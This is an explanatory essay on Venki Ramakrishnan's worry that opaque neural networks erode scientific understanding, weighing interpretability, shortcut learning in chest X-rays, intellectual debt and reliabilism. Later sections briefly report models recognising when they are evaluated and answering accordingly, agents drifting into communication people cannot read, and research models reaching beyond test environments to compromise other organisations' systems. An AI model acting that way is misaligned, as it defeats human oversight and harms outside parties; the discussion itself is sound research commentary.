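# Venki Ramakrishnan on losing human understanding to opaque AI

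## What the essay argues

Venki Ramakrishnan is a structural biologist in Cambridge who helped work out the atomic structure of the ribosome, the molecular machine that reads genetic information and makes proteins. The Royal Society's *Dr Venki Ramakrishnan OM FRS* lists his 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, shared with Thomas Steitz and Ada Yonath, and his presidency of the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from November 2015 to November 2020. His essay "Will Computers Become Our Overlords?" appeared in 2019 in *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays on AI that the literary agent John Brockman commissioned. Brockman took as his starting point Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control through feedback) and warned in 1950 about the place of machines in society. Brockman let contributors choose whether to discuss Wiener, and Ramakrishnan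 does not.

Quotations from the essay follow the pre-publication manuscript, which is online as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025). *Deep Thinking* was the book's working title. *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review of the printed book by the philosopher Evan Selinger (2019), quotes one sentence of the essay, which matches the manuscript.

Ramakrishnan worries that scientists will come to rely on conclusions that machines reach but people cannot follow. He discusses this loss of understanding in a few paragraphs, which make up fewer than 300 words of an essay that runs well over 2,000.

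### From airline computers to bacteria

Ramakrishnan opens with a joke that his former colleague Gérard Bricogne used to make, that carbon-based minds were only there to help silicon-based minds evolve. He replies that computers have, in a sense, already taken over, since banking, travel and calls to his grandson all run through them. He calls this a Faustian bargain, in which people gain convenience and lose control. He gives the example of a British Airways computer failure at Heathrow, when the airline's flights could not take off even though the planes, pilots and passengers were there and air-traffic control was working.

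People had at least written the programs in that story, but Ramakrishnan next argues that this is changing. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used methods that programmers had built with the help of grandmasters, and it added speed, memory and freedom from slips. He recalls an article that said hundreds of programmers had together beaten one man. These were algorithms "we understood at least in principle". The qualification is fair, because nobody could have followed Deep Blue's calculations position by position. Its makers could still say what each part of the program was for.

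Machine learning means making a program by adjusting it to fit data or feedback, instead of writing out its rules by hand. Ramakrishnan has in mind neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and no programmer picks their final values.

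His main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Go had seemed to need a particularly human kind of intelligence because it was so hard to calculate who was ahead. AlphaGo trained on thousands of games between strong human players and then on millions of games against itself. In 2016 it became the first program to beat a world champion (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). A successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games and ended up stronger.

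DeepMind then applied the method to chess. Starting from scratch, AlphaZero took less than 24 hours to surpass the best conventional chess programs, which could already beat the best humans. This makes Ramakrishnan's contrast clearer than Go alone would, because Deep Blue and AlphaZero played the same game. Deep Blue's programmers specified what makes a position good, whereas AlphaZero was given only the rules and learned this from the results of its own games.

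He expects large benefits from such programs, including earlier detection of tumours, safer roads and teaching fitted to each pupil. But he warns that a system that predicts loan defaults may give people lower scores for belonging to a minority group, and he thinks unnoticed biases in the data are a greater danger. Recommendations from Netflix or Amazon may reinforce people's existing tastes. A few companies hold so much personal data, money and talent that most governments may already be unable to resist them. One remedy he mentions is to let individuals own their data and control access to it. Military systems that outpace an enemy could start catastrophic wars, which he thinks would more likely be fought on computer networks than on battlefields.

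Ramakrishnan writes more about work than about understanding. He expects a large fraction of white-collar jobs to disappear, including those of accountants and many lawyers and doctors. He recalls that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week. Productivity rose but the short week never came, and Ramakrishnan agrees with the anthropologist David Graeber that much of the new work was pointless. He notes that most people waited almost a century to gain from the first industrial revolution, and doubts that voters in a democracy would wait that long. He considers a universal basic income, and using wealth from automation to pay for work in the arts, music and social care.

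Ramakrishnan discusses the loss of human understanding only after these points, and then explains why he does not expect a machine that thinks like a human. He says that talk of one "smacks of science fiction", partly because neuroscientists cannot yet explain even how a person remembers a phone number. Those doubts date from 2019 or earlier, but the worry about understanding does not depend on them. A program with no general intelligence that only finds patterns in genetic data could still leave biologists with results they cannot explain.

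The essay ends by returning to the overlords of its title. Ramakrishnan writes that human intelligence is one survival mechanism among others, comparable to digestion or the immune system, and that people fear AI because they believe intelligence makes them special. If anything takes over from humans, he writes, it will be bacteria, which live in places that would kill a person. He does not know whether AI will make people obsolete or enrich their lives. In his introduction to Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, a follow-up to the book, he also wrote that nobody can foresee where the technology will lead.

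On the contents page of the online edition of *Possible Minds*, Brockman (2019) sums up the essay with the line about intelligence making people special. Selinger, who reviewed all 25 contributions, instead picked a sentence from the passage on understanding.

### The argument in steps

"As a scientist, what bothers me is our potential loss of understanding," Ramakrishnan writes. He does not set out the reasoning formally, but it divides into steps:

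1. An experiment in his laboratory produces over a terabyte of data a day. Programs reduce the data to a result that people can interpret. Because people designed the algorithms in those programs, the scientists know what the programs are doing and feel that they grasp the result.
2. Neural networks are different. They recognise patterns and reach conclusions, "and we have no idea exactly how."
3. When a network uncovers a relationship, people do not understand it as they would if they had deduced it themselves from a theory.
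4. As data sets grow, people will no longer be able to analyse them, even with computers to help. They will rely entirely on computers to do the analysis.
5. When someone asks scientists how they know a thing, they will answer that the machine analysed the data and produced the conclusion.
6. One day a computer may produce "a mathematical theorem whose proof, or even whose statement, no human can understand."
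7. Therefore science would become philosophically different from what it has been, and the loss of understanding is disturbing.

Ramakrishnan hedges his premise, that scientists understand their own analyses, more than his conclusion. He writes that scientists "believe" they know what is happening in their data analysis and "feel" that they grasp the result. After saying that science will differ from the way people have done it, he adds "Or at least thought we had". He also mentions, in half a sentence, the objection that nobody knows how human brains reach conclusions either.

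The fourth step is a forecast, and he offers little support for it beyond the growth of the data. It is also stronger than he needs, because scientists could lose understanding in one field after another without ever relying on machines for everything.

The theorem differs somewhat from Ramakrishnan's other examples. Mathematicians do not find theorems by looking for patterns in terabytes of measurements, so the growth of data sets is irrelevant to it. A theorem also comes with a proof, unlike a pattern in data. Ramakrishnan treats two quite different cases as one. In the first, people understand the theorem's statement but not its proof, so they know what the machine has proved but not why it is true. In the second, they cannot understand even the statement, so they do not know what it has proved.

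Ramakrishnan's argument supports the claim that science would change, but he doesn't explain what anyone would lose if the machines' answers were right. He treats understanding as plainly worth having, as most scientists would. A reader who cares only about correct answers could accept every step up to the last and not be disturbed.

### Why knowing the training method is not enough

The essay's second step is the claim that people have "no idea" how a neural network reaches its answer, even though engineers build these networks and know in full detail how they train them. A single unit with two weights is enough to show how both can be true.

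Suppose a hospital wants to use the unit to identify high-risk pneumonia patients. For each patient, the unit receives one number for fever and one for breathlessness, each 1 if the patient has the symptom and 0 if not. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, where 1 means high risk and 0 means low risk. In the hospital's past records, every high-risk patient had both symptoms and every low-risk patient had neither.

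Training starts from random weights, say 0.7 for fever and −0.3 for breathlessness. A patient with both symptoms then scores 0.4, when the right answer is 1. Because both inputs are equal, the training rule raises both weights by the same amount until they add up to 1. They finish at 1.0 for fever and 0.0 for breathlessness. If the same training on the same records starts instead from −0.3 for fever and 0.7 for breathlessness, the weights finish at 0.0 and 1.0.

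Both versions fit the records perfectly, but for a new patient who is breathless without a fever, the first gives a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Someone who knew the training method and had read every record could not predict the score or say what it was based on, because the difference came from the random starting numbers.

With only two weights, anyone can see from them that one version relies on fever and the other on breathlessness. In a network with billions of weights, each answer depends on a vast number of them at once, so an engineer can print out every weight and still be far from knowing the reason for an answer. Ramakrishnan's "exactly" is therefore well chosen. People know in general how the network was produced, and they can recompute any answer it gives, but they cannot say what in the patient's case led to it.

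Something close to this happened with real pneumonia records. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* describes a research team that tried several kinds of program for deciding which patients could safely go home. Neural networks were right more often than any other method. Another method produced rules that a person could read, and one of them was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma puts such patients in much greater danger. The rule reflected a true pattern in the data, but it was terrible advice. The researchers and doctors noticed because they could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same records might well have picked up the same pattern, and they could not have detected it from the network's better overall score.

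### How it works, why it is true, whether it checks out

Ramakrishnan sometimes uses "understanding" to mean knowing how a program works and sometimes to mean knowing why its result is true. Both differ from being able to check the result.

Someone knows how a program works if they can say what its parts do and how they turned the input into the output. They know why a result is true if they understand the reason well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and see where it would fail. Checking, or verification, means establishing that a result is correct, which people can often do without either kind of knowledge.

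These often occur separately. If an opaque program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it without knowing how the program found them. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can confirm a theorem that no mathematician yet understands. And a neural network whose workings nobody understands might produce a proof short and clear enough for a student to follow.

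In Ramakrishnan's own field, scientists can know how a program works and still have most of the explaining to do. In *Soul of a Molecular Machine*, a conversation published on 1 May 2017 in Brockman's online magazine Edge, Ramakrishnan (2017) described how his laboratory now studies ribosomes with an electron microscope. The pictures are extremely noisy and show the molecules lying at random angles. Software combines them into a three-dimensional structure, and he still finds it amazing that this works. He knows what the algorithms do, but they give only the positions of the atoms. Why the ribosome joins up a protein so accurately is a question for chemistry, and biologists needed years of further work, using structures caught at different stages of the process, to find the answer.

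So the first step of the argument is a little hasty. "We designed the algorithms" implies that scientists know how the program works, but not that they grasp the result, if grasping it means knowing why it is true. A designed algorithm can give its users a fact without explaining it, just as a learned one can.

Ramakrishnan explains what he means by understanding most clearly in the same conversation, where he compares ribosomes to cars. Suppose a person knows only that petrol goes in, carbon dioxide and water come out, and somehow the car moves. "That's not an understanding of a car," he said. The person would also have to know how the engine connects to the pistons, the gearbox and the wheels. By that standard, people who use a reliable network, meaning one that gives correct results at a high rate over some stated range of cases, still don't understand it, because they know only what goes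 in and what comes out.

In these terms, the passage is about how programs work and why results are true. "No idea exactly how" refers to the workings of the program. The complaint that people have not deduced a relationship from a theory and the example of the theorem with the incomprehensible proof both concern why a result is true. Ramakrishnan does not say in the passage that people will be unable to check the machines' output. He comes closest in the imagined reply to "how do you know?", where he considers only scientists who point to the machine. They might also point to a new experiment that confirmed its prediction.

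### The 2017 version and the question of trust

Ramakrishnan did discuss checking in the earlier conversation, where he used the same train of thought for a different purpose. He had been president of the Royal Society for over a year and was worried about public trust in science. He said people had reason to trust science because scientists base their claims on evidence, and their competitors check those claims carefully so that no one gets away with something unsound. He thought this trust was now at risk for technical and cultural reasons.

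Ramakrishnan's technical reason was opaque data analysis, and his cultural reason was the internet, which had helped scientists a great deal but also filled up with pseudoscience in scientific-sounding language. He added that the press reports a dramatic first study, such as the one on the MMR vaccine, and ignores later studies that find no effect.

Ramakrishnan did not explain how opaque analysis weakens the checking that competitors do, but the mechanism is not hard to infer. A rival who doubts a claim can repeat the experiment, run the analysis again on new data, or look for a mistake in the reasoning. An opaque program still allows the first two but mostly prevents the third, because there is no chain of reasoning to inspect. Inspecting the reasoning is often the easiest and quickest way to find an error, so losing it harms science, though less than losing the ability to check results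 at all.

Ramakrishnan reuses much of the wording from the 2017 conversation in the essay but makes stronger claims. In 2017 he said that scientists were "getting more divorced from the data", with a machine as intermediary; in the essay he says they will rely on computers entirely. He had called the change "philosophically slightly different" from earlier practice, but in the essay he drops the word "slightly". He also adds two points that are absent from the 2017 passage, the theorem that no human can understand and the objection about human brains, which acknowledges a case on the other side. Concern about trust, his reason for raising the subject in 2017, is no longer part of the argument.

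In his note introducing the essay, Brockman restored a sentence from Ramakrishnan's 2017 text but altered it. In the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, he writes that trust is in danger of eroding because deep-learning computers are black boxes, then quotes Ramakrishnan: "This [erosion] is going to happen more and more". The bracketed word is an editorial insertion. In the 2017 text, "this" refers to scientists having to work out how to understand results from this kind of analysis, the problem Ramakrishnan raises in the sentence before. He was predicting that opaque analysis would become common as data sets grew, but with the insertion he appears to predict that trust in science will go on falling.

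The note then immediately quotes Ramakrishnan again, asking how the scientific community should "grapple with this". In 2017 he asked that several paragraphs later, and "this" referred to the pseudoscience and misreported studies he had discussed in between. He believed that opaque analysis put trust at risk, so the note is right about his general concern. But the forecast that trust will steadily erode is Brockman's, and Ramakrishnan doesn't make it in either text.

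## The case that losing understanding does real harm

Ramakrishnan does not say what harm losing understanding would do, but other writers have tried to. Several point out that AI systems sometimes give wrong answers, and argue that people who do not understand a system will struggle to notice an error, trace its cause or predict the next one.

### Errors that stay hidden

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA who studies cause and effect, discusses deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in his *Possible Minds* essay "The Limitations of Opaque Learning Machines". He grants that it gives the right result most of the time, but says that when it fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong and what should be fixed". Unlike ordinary software, a neural network has no faulty line of code for a programmer to find.

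A study published the year before the book shows how such an error can go unnoticed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a neural network on the combined images from NIH and Mount Sinai, and held back the Indiana images for testing.

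They measured success by the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| New images used for the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did far better on the mixture than on either hospital's images alone. If it had used only the lungs, mixing the images should not have helped so much. But in the mixture, an image from Mount Sinai was almost thirty times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH, so any clue to the hospital helped predict pneumonia. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. The researchers also trained another network to identify the hospital. It got at least 99.95% of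 the NIH and Mount Sinai images right, partly by using the small labels that mark the left or right side of an X-ray.

They then chose groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

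The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is a rough figure. The researchers also could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. The shortcut is still the best explanation, given the results from the controlled groups. Anyone who had tested the network only on the two hospitals that supplied its training images would have seen 0.931 and had no reason to suspect a problem.

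However, Zech and colleagues found the fault without reading the network's reasoning. They tested the network somewhere else, then experimented until they had a likely cause. Pearl's "clue" is therefore too strong, although people had to suspect the shortcut before they could test for it.

Researchers soon found the same fault in programs for detecting COVID-19. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that networks were accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from other sources. Networks could pick up differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, who judged that none of the COVID-19 models they examined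 had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods and biases.

The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 models for microscope images of tissue, with samples from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. The review also describes a partial fix by Zhang (2026), who filtered one model's output. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review cautions that a model can contain information about the hospital without relying on it, and that removing this information may also remove something medically useful, since hospitals treat different kinds of patients.

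So researchers can now look for this shortcut and sometimes remove most of it. Pearl's argument is stronger for shortcuts nobody has thought of yet.

Pearl would prefer programs that interpret data to programs that only fit it. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pearl describes interpreting data as using it together with a model of the processes that produced it. A causal model of this kind has named variables, so a person can read what it assumes. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* counters that the names can give false comfort. Calling a variable "tree" does not show that it reliably tracks trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking a unit in a neural network. This is a good reply for programs that work from raw images, but it is weaker where people measure the variables directly, as with a patient's temperature.

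### Debts that add up

In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain used the title phrase for what builds up when people use answers before anyone knows why they work. An error in one program is a limited problem if people use the program on its own. Zittrain was more concerned about what happens as such programs multiply.

Doctors used drugs they couldn't explain long before AI. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but no one explained how it works until 1995. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown, according to its leaflet. Zittrain thinks it would be silly to refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. But machine learning brings the same practice of using answers before anyone can explain them to almost every field, and the systems increasingly use one another's answers as inputs.

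This can go wrong in a hospital that uses two opaque systems. Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. For patients too ill to leave their beds, the odds are four times as high, at 4 to 9, which is a 31% chance. Staff X-ray these patients with a portable scanner.

System A is a neural network that reads X-rays. It has learned to recognise images from the portable scanner, though nobody knows this. When the lungs in such an image show no evidence for or against pneumonia, the network reports a 31% chance of the disease, which is correct because 31% of those patients have it.

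System B recommends antibiotics. It starts with a radiologist's estimate from the X-ray and adjusts it using the patient's notes. It has learned to multiply the odds by four for anyone confined to bed. A radiologist who looks only at the lungs would put the same patient at 10%. System B raises this to 31%, which is also correct.

The hospital then replaces the radiologist's estimate with System A's. System B receives odds of 4 to 9 and multiplies them by four again, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. If the hospital treats everyone above 50%, it will give antibiotics to every bedridden patient with an unrevealing X-ray, and 69% of those patients will not have pneumonia.

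Both systems had passed their own tests. An engineer who knew that System A responded to the type of scanner could have predicted the double counting. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to test the systems together, which is easy for two but soon becomes impractical as more are added. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. Zittrain points out that doctors often learn about bad drug interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

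He also gives a real case involving simple programs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a used textbook on Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day. Eisen worked out the rules with a little arithmetic, which would have been harder if two neural networks had set the prices.

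Zittrain proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where society relies on answers it cannot explain, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. He also suggests that companies place copies of widely used data sets and algorithms with academics. The comparison with debt is imperfect, because a borrower knows how much they owe, while nobody knows which unexplained answers will cause trouble. Aspirin relieved pain for 98 years before anyone explained how it worked. Zittrain's argument supports keeping track of opaque systems, especially where they are connected, but gives little reason to avoid all of them.

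### Mistaking use for understanding

Ramakrishnan imagines scientists who know that they do not understand a result and admit it when asked. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett fear that many scientists will not realise that they do not understand. They describe three ways in which researchers could believe they understand more than they do.

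People with the illusion of explanatory depth think they understand something in more detail than they do. A scientist might build a network that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and conclude that the phenomenon is understood. In experiments, online volunteers rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they were told that scientists understood it well, although they had learned nothing about the explanation. People who look things up on the internet overestimate what they know themselves, and so do students who answer test questions with help from AI.

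The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that scientists are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Something similar happened when social scientists moved studies online. They came to measure people's descriptions of themselves more often than their behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to run on a website.

An AI tool reflects the outlook of the people who built it and the viewpoints in the data they used. Someone under the illusion of objectivity believes that the tool has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's. Messeri and Crockett see this danger in proposals to use language models in place of human participants in experiments.

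The evidence is much better for explanatory depth than for the other two, which Messeri and Crockett expect to see as AI tools spread. But the experiments they cite for explanatory depth mostly tested members of the public and students, and a specialist working on a familiar problem may be harder to fool. Messeri and Crockett also accept that people confused prediction with explanation before AI.

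They do not expect better AI to cure these illusions, which is plausible for the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to notice that they don't know how a tool works when it fails, and better AI would fail less often. Their suggestions are mostly for researchers, such as being clear about why they want to use AI and working in teams whose members think differently. They consider the risk low when scientists use AI for something they could do themselves, such as writing routine code.

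### Losing interest in understanding

In June 2026 *Science* published "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to understand AI well enough to oversee it and catch risks before these become too deeply embedded to undo. They do not ask anyone to follow every parameter of a system, but they think even this more limited understanding is getting harder to achieve.

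One reason is what Horvitz and West call operational opacity. Developers now use AI systems to design and improve other AI systems in repeated cycles. People can see that performance has improved after each cycle, but they know less and less about why. Horvitz and West propose that any system that contributes to this work also produce explanations and records that people can examine.

Horvitz and West use the term "interactional opacity" for what happens when groups of AI agents exchange messages in ways people cannot follow. The agents' behaviour may be coherent within the group even as their messages drift away from human language and human ways of reasoning. They want researchers to study such groups and to encourage communication that people can read. Small signs of this drift have already appeared. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents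 that appeared in January 2026. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and some stopped using English, though Asimov Press considers the content closer to "AI slop" than to science.

Horvitz and West also describe a growing imbalance. An assistant that works with someone for years can build a detailed model of that person's preferences, fears and need to belong, while the person learns little about the assistant. They also want tests that are closer to real use, because models may come to recognise when they are being evaluated and give the answers evaluators expect.

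Their most unusual warning is that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Pettersen's commentary on the editorial, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), suggests how this could happen. People let a system summarise a text, then interpret it, then judge it, and eventually regard checking its work as a waste of effort. Pettersen cites research by Lee and colleagues (2025), which indicates that people with a lot of confidence in generative AI may think less critically about a task. This evidence concerns individual users and falls well short of showing that a whole society is losing interest.

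Zittrain worried about a similar change in institutions. Companies own much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that work. If public funding also rewards such answers, academics will have less reason to look for explanations.

In medical imaging, at least, this has not happened. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for stopping networks from using shortcuts, and in September *Beyond Classification* (2026) looked for the fault in how a network combines parts of an image. Eight years after the pneumonia study, researchers in this field are still trying to find out what their networks respond to. But they have an obvious incentive to do so because the networks still fail, and Horvitz and West's warning applies more to systems that work.

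### Is it enough that some expert understands?

The strongest objection to this argument is that people already depend on things they do not understand. Few passengers could explain how a jet engine works, and few patients know what a pill does in the body, yet their trust in both is usually justified.

People usually reply that some expert does understand, or could. Messeri and Crockett use the term "communities of knowledge" for groups whose members benefit from what other members know. For example, a passenger can rely on engineers without learning engineering.

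This reply works well for aircraft. After two Boeing 737 Max jets crashed, analysts pointed to new engines that tended to push the nose up, and to software that Boeing had added to push it down. The passengers' ignorance didn't matter much, because other people understood the parts well enough to say what had probably gone wrong and what to change. Pearl complains that nobody understands deep learning systems that well.

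The reply is much weaker for medicines. For most of a century no expert could explain how aspirin worked, and regulators approved modafinil without knowing its mechanism. Patients relied on evidence that the drugs worked. The objection is therefore partly right, because people can sometimes do well when nobody understands how something works. Even so, the eventual explanation of aspirin gave researchers ideas for better painkillers. Also, a pill stays the same after its trial, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

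Perhaps experts could understand AI if they tried hard enough, though the historian George Dyson denies this in his own *Possible Minds* essay. In what he calls the third law, any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. He may be right about complete understanding, but partial understanding can be enough. Doctors don't know every molecular process in a patient, but they know enough to recognise many problems and intervene. The practical question is whether experts can know that much about a given AI system, and operational opacity would make this harder even for the people who build it.

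Experts also need access to what they are checking. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta recently disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this, but says that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. In 2017 Ramakrishnan argued that science can be trusted because competitors check each other's claims. If Holz is right, competitors could not do that here, however expert they were.

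## The case that reliable results are enough

Holz complained that outsiders could not check anything. When they can check, it is less clear why they must also understand. Several philosophers and scientists argue that a good enough record of correct results can justify trust without understanding.

### Brains are opaque too

Ramakrishnan himself mentions the objection that nobody knows how human brains reach conclusions, so perhaps neural networks change nothing. In the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, his only answer is that he finds the potential loss of understanding disturbing "nevertheless".

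The objection that reliable results are enough deserves a fuller answer, because scientists have always used conclusions whose origin nobody could trace. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika discuss the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who arrived at results without working through the steps in between. Hassabis calls this intuition, meaning knowledge that people gain from experience but cannot consciously reach or spell out. Other mathematicians could not see how Ramanujan had found his results, but they tried to prove them rather than dismiss them.

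One can reply on Ramakrishnan's behalf that scientists ask one another for reasons, not for an account of how their neurons fired. A biologist who explains how the ribosome works can point to a structure and measurements, and a rival can test these without knowing anything about the biologist's brain. If a network gives only a score, the rival can test only that score.

The reasons people give for a conclusion may not be what led them to it, because people often construct explanations afterwards. A doctor who decides within seconds that a patient is seriously ill may later cite the pulse, and sincerely believe it, when the patient's colour prompted the judgement. If such an explanation is good enough from a doctor, it should be good enough from a language model, which can also give reasons when asked.

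This is a good point about how minds work, but it matters less for why a result is true. A proof is valid whatever went on in its author's head. So the objection shows that science can do without knowing how a thinker works, but it doesn't remove the need for reasons why a result is true.

Human errors are also more familiar. People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) describes how Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2013, asked a chatbot for four restaurants in Hangzhou, went looking for them, and found that none existed. A human guide might have recommended four bad restaurants but would be unlikely to invent them all.

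### Medicines that nobody could explain

Zittrain used aspirin as an example of intellectual debt. Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used it for almost the opposite purpose. He also cited lithium, which steadies mood for reasons doctors still do not know, and argued that if careful testing is good enough for these drugs, it can be good enough for an opaque program.

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski quote London's description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that a treatment is associated with recovery, but have no theory that predicts it and cannot trace the mechanism. Neural networks have the same three features. Medical researchers therefore use randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment.

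London also argued that explanations can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. Researchers also had to stop a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early, because among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often. A plausible explanation had made doctors more confident in a treatment than the evidence justified. If hospitals choose a less accurate program because they can understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed.

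London even had an answer to the pneumonia records in which asthma seemed to make patients safer. Those patients did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A program that rates them as low-risk therefore correctly predicts what happens under normal treatment, and the rating is wrong only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment. He recommended testing a program for one particular decision and using it only for that. This is sensible advice, although the researchers in that case found the mismatch by reading a rule.

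Levitt makes a similar argument about regulators, who ask for evidence that a medicine is safe and effective but do not insist on a full explanation of how it works. "Biology is working with black boxes all the time," he told People's Daily Online.

Researchers have begun to test AI in this way. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial by Lång and colleagues (2023) of 80,033 women who came for breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her scans read either by two people or by one person with help from an AI system. In the first results, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI group's scans took much less of the readers' time. The researchers could establish this without explaining how the system judged a scan.

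When a medical AI system is opaque, a second program can produce explanations of its answers afterward. Critics say these explanations only approximate what the system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still help doctors understand how the system behaves, make doctor and system more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. This matters because doctors treat the patients, and even a very accurate program doesn't help if doctors distrust and ignore it.

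London could accept most of this argument, since it rests on the results that explanations bring, and a trial could measure those results. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin poses a harder challenge. She argues that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Where Rudin is right, a hospital that picks the opaque model gives up understanding without gaining accuracy.

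The comparison with drugs also has limits. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that experience has shown that trials work for drugs despite their opacity, and that the same kind of experience is still needed for machine learning. They also borrow an imagined case from Grote and Freiesleben, in which a program diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, the usual symptoms change. People could predict that the program would get worse only if they knew which symptoms it relied on.

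### When a record is good enough

London's argument needs a general account of when people may trust a result they cannot trace. The best-known one is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek developed it in *Grounds for trust* (2018) for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

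A lucky streak does not count. The process must *tend* to give correct results, as a good espresso machine tends to make good espresso. Researchers also need grounds for thinking that it does, and Durán and Formanek name four:

- **Verification and validation.** In their usage, verification means confirming that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose. Validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real world.
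- **Robustness.** Researchers build several quite different models and see whether they agree. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy person by person, then compared this with a model of linked populations. A result that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk of either.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
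- **Expert knowledge.** This is the weakest of the four, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Researchers must also be able to say why they trust the checks. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Still, their theory lets Ramakrishnan's imagined scientist answer "how do you know?" by describing how people tested the machine, which is a much better answer than citing the machine's output.

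*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the theory as depending only on an algorithm's propensity to produce trustworthy outputs. Durán's recent version requires more than a good score, and his example in *Beyond transparency* (2025) shows why. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954. When they shuffled the labels randomly and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level, so the network had found some real pattern in the photographs.

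Durán argues that people still shouldn't believe the program's verdicts about who is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and courts, and no sound science connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. He therefore sorts the grounds for trust into three groups: technical performance, sound use of scientific concepts and theories, and acceptance by other researchers after debate and testing. This seems right, but it partly supports Ramakrishnan, because judging whether a program's categories make sense requires understanding the subject, even if nobody understands how the program works.

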